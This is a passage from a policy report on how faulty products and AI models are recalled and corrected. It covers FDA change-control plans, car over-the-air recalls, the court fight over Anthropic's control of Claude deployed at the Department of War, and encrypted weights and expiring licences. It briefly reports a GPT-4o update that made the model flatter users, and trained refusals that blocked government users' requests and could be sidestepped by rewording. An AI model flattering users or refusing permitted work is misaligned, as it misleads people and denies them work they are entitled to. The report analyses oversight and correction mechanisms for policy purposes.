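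Manufacturers have begun to use such plans. Fibresolve is a cloud-based program that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan allowed sensitivity, the share of true cases found, to fall by no more than 10 points. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% (interval for the change: −1.2 to +9.1 points), so the update passed. This result rules out a large loss but does not prove a gain. The maker, whose staff co-wrote the paper, had already used these 300 patients to validate the first version, so the test also provides little information about how the update performs in other hospitals.

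An authorised plan removes the wait for permission, but the hospital still has to get the new version. The FDA suggests that a plan also address whether updates will install automatically or need a technician, whether every site will get the same version, whether users may opt out, and when the manufacturer would go back to the previous version. The agency does not prescribe the answers, so a plan may let a hospital keep the old software.

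### Philips: a recall that took five years

On 14 June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled several models of breathing machine because of a fault that a software update could not fix. They included ventilators and the CPAP machines that blow air through a mask at night to keep the airways of people with sleep apnoea open. FDA's *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* explains that the foam used to reduce noise and vibration in the machines could break down into black particles and invisible chemicals.

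Many of the machines were in patients' bedrooms, and Philips had to ask the owners to register. After more than nine months, the FDA estimated that only half had done so, according to Drugwatch's *FDA* (2022). In March 2022 the FDA called the company's efforts inadequate and ordered it to notify patients and others of the danger. According to the FDA record of the case, the agency's later measures included a proposal to order repairs, replacements or refunds, and a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce.

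The FDA also objected to one of the progress figures, a total of 2,460,000, because it included repair kits that Philips had sent to its own repair centres and that had not yet helped any patient.

Philips completed the steps required by its US recall plan for sleep devices on 6 July 2026, just over five years after the recall began. Philips says that by 2 November it had "remediated" 2.685 million US patients out of 2.685 million actionable registrations. An actionable registration is one with all the information Philips needs to provide a remedy, so the total leaves out owners who never registered or whose details are incomplete. A remediated patient may have received a new machine or a payment, or Philips may have shipped the replacement to a medical equipment supplier instead of the patient.

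The February figures, which Sleep Review reported, make the definition more important. Philips counted 2.683 million remediated patients and 2.691 million actionable registrations, a gap of about 8,000. By November it had remediated only about 2,000 more patients, while actionable registrations had fallen by about 6,000, so most of the gap apparently closed because Philips dropped registrations from the count. It may have had good reasons to do so, such as duplicates or patients who never replied, but the final figure is not evidence that all the faulty machines are out of use.

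OpenAI, by contrast, replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and its users did not have to register or return anything. Most medical software falls between these two cases. A company that runs its product in the cloud, as Fibresolve's maker does, can switch every hospital to a corrected version at once, but it must test the correction more carefully than OpenAI tested its chatbot. If the software runs on a hospital's own machine, a technician may have to install the correction. Correcting software avoids the delay of manufacturing and posting millions of replacements, but if a machine is offline, it is still hard to find an owner who has moved or resold it. None of the three recall studies compares how quickly hospitals received physical and software corrections, and car recalls provide better evidence on that point.

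Philips remained in business throughout. Under the consent decree, it continues to service machines in use in the US and supply parts for them. In February 2026, it still had to meet the decree's requirements before it could resume selling new machines there (Philips, 2026). Its customers had a supplier that could afford a remedy and a court that could enforce its promises.

### Argus II: an implant without a supplier

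People who received the Argus II retinal implant were less fortunate. The device, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave some blind people limited artificial vision. A camera in the patient's glasses sent images to a small wearable computer, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that Second Sight had stopped making the implant in 2019 and nearly gone out of business in 2020. More than 350 people worldwide had received its retinal implants.

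Nobody removed the implants or switched them off, so patients whose equipment worked could keep using it. That might not have been possible if the images had needed processing on the company's servers. But patients could not make a new processing unit when theirs broke, and removing the implant would have required another operation.

Recall law can require a manufacturer to warn patients and correct a fault, but a company without money or engineers may be unable to comply. The manufacturer must also keep records of minor corrections for two years beyond a device's expected life, even after production stops, but this does not ensure that anyone can make repairs. Patients would have been better protected if another firm had held the designs, software and spare parts, with permission to use them if Second Sight withdrew its support. The same arrangement could protect the owner of a household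 robot.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The most useful precedent is that a supplier can have a duty to correct a product it doesn't own. A legislator could require the company behind a household robot to report serious faults within 10 working days, write to every known owner and check how many had installed the fix. If the robots were connected, the company could do a Level A check by reading each one's software version instead of telephoning owners. For a model on a customer's premises, the company could ask the customer to confirm the version in writing.

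The FDA's system also relies on each device having an intended use. The agency can judge the hazard of an alarm that misses emergencies because it knows who uses the alarm and for what. A general-purpose model may answer a cook, a lawyer and a nurse, and the same fault could be trivial for one and dangerous for another. Classifying a fault in the model would require information that the developer may not have about all the products built on it.

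This also makes change control plans harder to apply to general models. The maker of the intensive care alarm can test for missed emergencies and false alarms, and the plan sets limits for both. A developer could set similar limits for how a general model refuses dangerous requests or how accurately it answers medical questions, but an update could stay within all of them and still make the model worse in a way nobody had thought to measure, as the update that made GPT-4o flatter users did. A plan is more practical for a narrow product built on the model, such as an assistant that only summarises X-ray reports, as long as its maker can keep the same version of the underlying model until it has tested the next one.

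Registers of units work for robots and other machines with serial numbers. Hosted models hardly need a register, because the developer knows which accounts use them. A developer that publishes weights could not carry out even a 2% effectiveness check, because it has no list of users to sample.

Governments already have some power over AI models. The US government forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and EU law includes corrective duties. The FDA's power differs from the Fable 5 order in that published rules state the level of danger that justifies action and give the manufacturer a right to be heard. The rules also include an exception because withdrawal can do harm. A recall power for AI would need a similar exception, since a hospital that depends on an AI system to prioritise emergency patients might be safer with a faulty version for another week than with none.

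## Whether corrections reach products in use: vehicles

Carmakers in the US must report how many vehicles they have fixed in each recall, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the figures. The medical device studies lack comparable figures. Most recall fixes require a workshop visit, but a growing number are over-the-air updates, which are software changes sent to the car over a network.

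### When an update is a recall

Under US law, a carmaker that sends a software update to correct an unreasonable safety risk has started a recall, even if the car never goes to a workshop, but an update that only adds a feature or improves performance is not a recall. Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* advises carmakers to decide which type an update is before sending it, because a company that fails to meet its recall duties can face an investigation and heavy penalties.

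The maker must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days and generally has to repair it free of charge. It must write to owners by first-class mail, even if an update has already fixed their cars. It must also keep a list of the owners and lessees affected, and file at least eight quarterly and three annual progress reports. In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) proposed electronic notices in addition to the letters.

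Federal law does not require individual owners to have recalled cars repaired, according to *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law does forbid companies to rent out a car with an open recall or to sell a new car with one.

Outside the US, many countries also regulate the update system itself. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), came into force in January 2021 and covers cars, lorries, tractors and other vehicles whose software can be updated. A maker must have a software update management system, a set of procedures that an approval authority inspects. The procedures must let the maker record each software version, identify which vehicles an update suits, and check whether the update affects any function the authority has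 approved.

Approved functions such as steering carry a software identification number so an inspector can tell which version a car is running. The maker must protect updates against tampering and tell the user what an update will change. UL, a testing company, explains that a car must also be able to return to its earlier software if an update fails or stops halfway. The regulation governs how a maker sends updates but does not set how many years the maker must keep sending them.

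### Waymo, Tesla and openpilot

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides and keeps the cars. It knows which software each car is running, can replace that software, and can order the whole fleet off a type of road.

Tesla can remotely update the software in cars it has sold, but unlike Waymo, it cannot take those cars off the road while it works on a fix.

Comma.ai publishes the code of openpilot, a driver-assistance program that owners install on a small device connected to a car from another manufacturer. Anyone may alter the code and distribute their own version. Comma.ai can publish a correction when it finds a fault, but an owner who runs an altered version gets the correction only when the person who maintains that version adds it. The carmaker can't help much either, since it may not know the device is there.

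The recall rules fit openpilot less well than they fit the two companies with fleets. NHTSA's *49 CFR 573*, the regulation on defect reports, applies to manufacturers of vehicles and vehicle equipment. A company that sells a driver-assistance device could plausibly count as an equipment manufacturer. It is much less clear that someone who posts a modified copy of the code for free would count, and that person has no list of owners to notify.

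### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo filed four software recalls between May 2025 and July 2026.

| Fault | Vehicles | First event in the filing | When the cars got the fix | Days from first event to last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with gates and chains | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 753 |
| Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 56 |
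| Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Driving limits on 20 April 2026; final fix still in development on 6 May | Same day for the limits |
| Entering motorway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 79 |

In the three cases where Waymo had completed an update, sending the software took 12 to 49 days. Most of the remaining time went on noticing the fault, finding its cause, and writing and testing a correction, and owning every car does little to shorten these steps. When NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, Waymo already knew that its cars hit gates and chains and was working on better software, but according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the last car got the new version more than seven months later.

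Waymo introduced the school bus fault through a software update. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo counted 12 police citations and no collisions.

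Owning the fleet was most useful when Waymo had no software fix ready. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, and the flood swept it away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo barred its cars from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company also suspended its San Antonio service for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then, according to The Washington Times (2026). O'Brien and colleagues recommend the same measures, use-case limits and shutdowns, for AI models. Tesla could send a warning or disable a feature after a similar accident, but its customers would still decide whether to drive.

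A quick restriction can also be too narrow. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began returning to motorways on 25 June, after nine days of updating the fleet.

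Waymo sent no recall letters in these cases because none of its customers owned the cars. It filed the gates recall more than four months after the last car had received the new software. For a company in this position, a recall is mainly a public record of a fault and its correction, which the regulator can check later.

### How many cars get the fix

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot in foreseeable ways. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and sent an over-the-air update.

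NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed 89.7% of the recalled cars with the update by March 2024, 98.4% a year later and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

Workshop recalls reach far fewer cars in the same time. GAO, citing NHTSA, reports that 69% of passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had received the remedy 15 months after it became available. NHTSA reports 60% by the fifth quarter for all vehicles that the major makers of cars and light trucks recalled between 2014 and 2018. The recall of Takata air bags, which have killed 27 people in the US, reached almost 80%, but only after carmakers contacted owners at least monthly, offered loan cars and mobile repairs, and recruited insurers and state vehicle departments to help find owners.

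Applied to a fleet of a million cars, the rates leave these numbers without a fix:

| Recall | Share fixed | Cars left in a fleet of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Major makers' recalls of 2014–2018, fifth quarter | 60% | 400,000 |
| Passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, after 15 months | 69% | 310,000 |
| Takata air bags, after years of outreach | Almost 80% | Just over 200,000 |
| Tesla Autopilot, first quarterly report | 89.7% | 103,000 |
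| Tesla Autopilot, fifth quarterly report | 98.4% | 16,000 |
| Tesla Autopilot, eighth quarterly report | 98.8% | 12,000 |
| Waymo school buses, when Waymo filed the recall | 100% | 0 |

After about 15 months, the typical workshop recall leaves nearly twenty times as many cars unfixed as Tesla's update did. When Tesla first reported its progress, after less than four months, the update had already fixed a larger share of cars than the Takata campaign did.

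The comparison is limited because it sets averages over many recalls against one recall by one company, and the Tesla fleet was probably younger than average. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, which covers recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025, includes rates from 0% to 100%. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls with each other, partly because makers sometimes run short of parts. That is a good reason not to rank carmakers by these rates, but it matters less here because avoiding parts shortages is one of the advantages of a software fix.

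Tesla fixed only 1,858 of the remaining cars in the final quarter of 2025, which left 23,728 unfixed. Some of those are probably not in use, since the recall covers cars built as early as 2012 and Tesla reported none as scrapped, stolen or exported. Others may belong to people who have no connection where they park or who ignore the prompt to install the update. Tesla reported no owners as unreachable by letter, so missing addresses do not seem to be the main problem.

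### Whether the fix works

Tesla's quarterly reports count the cars that received the remedy but do not measure whether drivers became more attentive. NHTSA had doubts about this, and on 25 April 2024, just over four months after Tesla filed the recall, it opened a recall query, the agency's procedure for checking whether a remedy is adequate.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that cars with the update had crashed, and it lists 20 crashes in all. The agency's preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Tesla had told NHTSA that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. A car could therefore count as fixed even if its driver had never used that part of the remedy.

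NHTSA also asked why Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems without including them in the recall. For regulators, this is a weakness of easy updating. A maker can hardly correct two million cars unnoticed when every repair needs a workshop, but with an update channel it can correct a safety fault in an ordinary release. Unless it reports the change as a recall, the public has no record of the fault and no progress reports.

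Other Tesla cases have ended with less dispute. In June 2026 NHTSA closed its analysis of power-steering failures in about 376,000 cars, which Tesla had recalled in early 2025 and corrected remotely, according to Quartz (2026). In April it had closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move their cars by phone, which covered nearly 2.6 million cars. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported about 100 crashes and no injuries. Tesla had updated the software, but NHTSA based its conclusion on the crashes' low speeds and minor damage, so the closure is only weak evidence that the updates worked.

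Waymo's software fix for illegally passing school buses reached every car but did not fully solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB are looking into further Austin incidents from January 2026.

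In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

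The update may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the corrected software had been on the road for almost a year when NHTSA opened the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 20 in the ten months after it, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from five to two. The real totals are not public, and a proper comparison would also need the number of school buses that the cars met. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which is one of the things the query will examine.

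Waymo had told NHTSA that the update addressed the fault, but its cars kept passing buses. A recall can have a completion rate of 100% even when the remedy is only partly effective. Likewise, a new filter on a hosted AI model can apply to every user at once and still miss many of the requests it should block.

### When the seller fails or changes the terms

An update channel is useful only while somebody maintains it. Fisker, an American maker of electric cars, went bankrupt in 2024. Its customers owned their cars but depended on the company's servers for software updates and connected services. To correct a fault remotely, a carmaker needs engineers who understand the code, servers that can reach the cars, and the digital keys that make a car accept new software. If a bankruptcy sale separates these, or nobody wants them, owners can no longer receive corrections remotely.

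Fisker's customers were in a similar position to patients with Argus II implants. For a purely mechanical fault, an independent garage may find or make a part. A software fault is harder to fix, because the garage would need the source code and a way to get a modified version past the car's security. If another firm held the code and keys in reserve, as one could have for the implants, it would have to guard them closely, since anyone who stole the keys might be able to send software to every car.

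A maker that stays in business can still change its terms. It might offer driver assistance only by subscription, so that a customer who owns the car loses the feature when they stop paying. US recall law limits this, because a maker generally has to fix safety defects free of charge. It may charge for automatic steering, but it should not require a subscription to fix dangerous steering. The same rule would suit household robots, which are likely to combine a purchased machine with paid services.

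### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Tesla corrected almost 99% of the cars in its Autopilot recall even though it had sold them, which suggests that a sale is not the main obstacle to correcting a product. Owning its fleet let Waymo do better, but only by one or two percentage points once Tesla's update had had a year to spread. The larger benefit of ownership was that Waymo could restrict or suspend driving before a fix existed. The case for leasing a connected household robot therefore has to rest on that emergency power, since selling it with an update channel delivers ordinary patches nearly as well.

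Of the three, openpilot is the most like an open-weight model, and its completion rate is the hardest to calculate because nobody has a full list of the copies. The high rate for Tesla's update is therefore no evidence that patches to published models will spread in the same way.

Another difference is who fails to update. Car owners who miss a safety fix are mostly forgetful, busy or offline, and they have little reason to prefer the faulty version. If they drive about as much as everyone else, fixing 98.8% of the cars removes roughly 98.8% of the danger that the fix can remove. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that gives bad advice by accident, such as the robot that recommends mixing cleaning products.

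It does not carry over to deliberate misuse. A model that will help with cyberattacks because of a flaw in its safeguards might have a million copies, 50 of them held by criminals. If all but 12,000 holders install the fix, the completion rate equals Tesla's, but all 50 criminals can be among the 12,000. They want the flaw, so they will keep the old version, and the patch will not reduce the danger from their copies.

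Businesses that run a model on their own machines may also have legitimate reasons to wait, like the care homes in the earlier example that were still testing a patch after a month. Car owners don't need to test an update themselves, because a car is a finished product and the maker has already done the testing. Patches to business systems would probably spread more slowly than Tesla's, even if the developer could send them just as easily.

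## Whether a developer controls a closed model on a customer's machines

A developer that supplies a closed model for use on other people's machines keeps the weights secret but may have little other control over the model. Two American courts examined this issue in 2026, after Anthropic challenged the decision of the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, to label the company a security risk. The Department feared, among other things, that Anthropic could disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation. Anthropic said it had no way to do this.

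### The contract and the demand for "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

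Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks out a target, decides that it meets the conditions for an attack, and fires without a person's decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law on surveillance predated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law and the military should set the limits, not a supplier. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted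 a senior official who objected that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block one.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

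### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a risky technology supplier. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
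| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security need justifies delay |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

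Under both laws the Secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Department may choose its own contractors, but objected that a law aimed at saboteurs was being used against a supplier that had openly refused a contract term.

### What the California court found

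The Department's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic added new data. In his view, the Department would be depending on a black box controlled by a hostile company.

Judge Lin found no evidence of such control. Her findings describe what a developer can and cannot do once it has delivered a model on these terms:

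- Anthropic hands the model to the Department or its main contractor. After that it cannot access, alter or shut down the model.
- A deployed model is static, so it does not change or degrade by itself. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software, but has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
- Cloud companies and the Department test each new model before approving it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
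- Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene.
- The ban on the two uses is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

Most of this came from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government did not rebut him, and it relied on his account of the testing in its own argument. By August it had also retreated from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

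The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Judge Lin accepted that many defence suppliers could try to secretly add an unwanted function to an update. But the Department decides when to install a new model, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing software had found anything malicious. She saw no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had stated its objections openly and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. She read § 3252 as covering covert acts, not stubbornness over contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

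Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty can exist even if the supplier has no remote access, and it became central to the second case.

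### What the D.C. Circuit decided

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict. They also told both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. Jones Walker, a law firm, noted that Judge Lin had already examined that question when she temporarily blocked the other designation in March. The firm wrote that if the appeals court read the evidence as she had, the technical case for the § 4713 designation would fail too.

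The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on what Anthropic does before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, summarised the reasons at the start of the opinion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. None of these reasons requires Anthropic to have any access to a model after delivery.

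The majority was right that a static model can still fail its user. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse a kind of task, the refusal remains when the weights are frozen, and the customer's tests may not include the request that triggers it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas had raised this concern at the May hearing, calling the model "still unpredictable". In April the judges had also noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates, so each update could bring new restrictions.

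Some of the supporting evidence looks weaker in Judge Lin's account. In 2025 Claude refused prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to solve the problem. The disputed military operation appears to be one that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

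The models that replaced Claude are also unpredictable, since other developers train their models to refuse requests too, so unpredictability cannot be the whole reason for excluding one company. Anthropic, unlike its rivals, refused the contract term, and the majority considered that a legitimate reason. The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Department had acted on this refusal and not on Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

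The wording of the statutes partly explains why the rulings differ. Section 3252 requires an adversary, whereas § 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. But both also mention sabotage and malicious functions, so a judge could read § 4713's broader words as covering only similar misconduct. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent concerned the definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing she had seen no evidence of malice. If openly announced training counts as manipulation, an agency could use § 4713 against almost any developer that builds safeguards into its models.

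On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, § 4713 allows the Department to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic has no legal basis, as the government conceded.

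### Training, access, contract and new versions

Dividing "control" into four parts makes the two rulings easier to reconcile. Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks Claude Gov to build profiles of thousands of Americans from location data.

The model may refuse because of training Anthropic did before delivery. The refusal needs no connection to Anthropic, and Anthropic won't know about it. Such refusals are also imprecise, so the analyst might get the profiles by rewording the request, and a colleague with a legitimate question about a foreign suspect might be refused.

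If the model complies, Anthropic has no access that would let it notice or stop the work. The contract still prohibits the work if it amounts to mass surveillance. If a leak revealed the breach, Anthropic could sue or end the agreement, but neither step would switch off the copy.

Anthropic also decides what to train into the next version and whether to offer one. The Department can test that version, reject it and keep using the old one. Refusing to supply new models therefore puts little pressure on a customer at first and more as the old model falls behind. Michael said that relying on one supplier had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often.

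The lack of access matters for accidents as well as misuse. When GPT-4o had problems, OpenAI restored an earlier version itself in about a day. Anthropic could not do the same if it discovered that a deployed model misread satellite images. It would have to warn the Department, supply a replacement and wait for the tests. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, it would at least know whom to warn.

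### Seven months to remove Claude

The Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The California court dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court, gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

Some agencies that reached Claude through shared platforms or websites had cut it off much sooner. The federal personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. In the military's classified systems, other companies had built Claude into larger products, including Maven, which the Department uses to analyse intelligence data.

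On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

The BBC gave a different account in early October, reporting that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools and that its analysts had had to switch from Claude to other models in Maven (reprinted in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official warned that such systems are not plug-and-play and are painful to remove, according to a Taiwanese report on the BBC's findings (吳,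 *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, 2026).

Removal therefore took about seven months, roughly one more than the order allowed. Claude kept working throughout, even as Anthropic and the Department fought in two courts. Anthropic never tried to cut the Department off, so the episode does not show whether it could have. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The delay does show how dependent a customer can become on a model held on its own systems, even after deciding to remove it.

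### Encrypted weights and confidential computing

Anthropic lacked access because of how the Department deployed Claude. A developer can keep more control by designing the deployment for that purpose, as Google does when it supplies Gemini on hardware it manages at the customer's site.

The person who runs an ordinary server can read anything in its memory, including a model's weights while the model is answering. Confidential computing, the memory encryption that Google uses for Gemini, prevents this by creating a sealed area in the hardware that even the customer's own operating system cannot read. A developer can use it to release a model under conditions:

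1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, but keeps the key.
2. The customer's machine opens a sealed area and loads the developer's software into it. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the key into the sealed area, where the machine decrypts the weights.

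The fingerprint can protect a filter inside the sealed area as well as the weights, because a customer who removes the filter changes the fingerprint and does not get the key. The same check can stop a customer from fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. Confidential computing cannot stop misuse that the filter misses, and it does not by itself show the developer any prompts. Many customers want it because it can hide their data from the supplier.

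It also lets the developer revoke access only slowly. The developer can refuse the next request for a key, but a machine that already has the key may keep running until someone restarts it, unless the software must request the key again at regular intervals.

Hardware that can protect a model's weights on a customer's machines is widely available in 2026. Nvidia has included the feature in its main data-centre chips since the H100, and Intel and AMD offer it in server processors. Both the processor and the graphics chip need it, or the weights would be exposed as they pass between the two. The developer must also trust the chipmakers to secure each chip's built-in secret, because a customer who extracted it could forge the chip's signature. Researchers have broken this kind of protection by attaching equipment between a processor and its memory. A customer such as a hospital has little reason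 to attempt that, but a foreign intelligence service might.

Google's managed version is for sites with a network connection. On an isolated network, the customer's machine cannot reach a key server at the developer's offices, so the developer must install one on the site or send someone with the key. Once the site can unlock the model on its own, encryption can still keep the weights secret, but the developer can no longer withdraw them remotely.

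### Licence keys that expire

A developer can instead supply a licence file that states who may run the model, on which machine, and until when. The developer signs the file so the customer cannot change the expiry date. The software checks the file each time it starts, or every few hours, and stops after that date unless the customer has installed a new file.

The developer can end access without reaching the machine by not renewing its key, but the model keeps running until the current key expires. If a key lasts 90 days and the developer decides to revoke access at a random moment, the model will run for another 45 days on average and 90 at most. A one-week key cuts the maximum to seven days but requires 52 renewals a year, and a lost email or unpaid invoice at any renewal could shut down a system that people need.

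An expiry date is easy to defeat if the weights are not encrypted, because the customer can load them into software that does not check the date. The customer can also set the machine's clock back. A developer who is serious about enforcing the date therefore combines the licence with confidential computing and a clock that the customer cannot change.

Expiring licences are routine in business software. Nvidia uses them for software that divides one graphics chip among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine borrows a licence for a limited time from a licence server, which the customer can run inside an isolated network. This arrangement suits a company that mainly wants payment, but it helps a developer withdraw a dangerous model only if the licences held by the customer's server also expire.

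The Department of War's case shows why some customers would refuse such terms. If Claude Gov had needed a new key every 90 days and Anthropic had issued the last one on 27 February, the model would have stopped working on 28 May, more than four months before the Department finished replacing it. Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation would then have been correct.

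### Chips that need renewed authorisation

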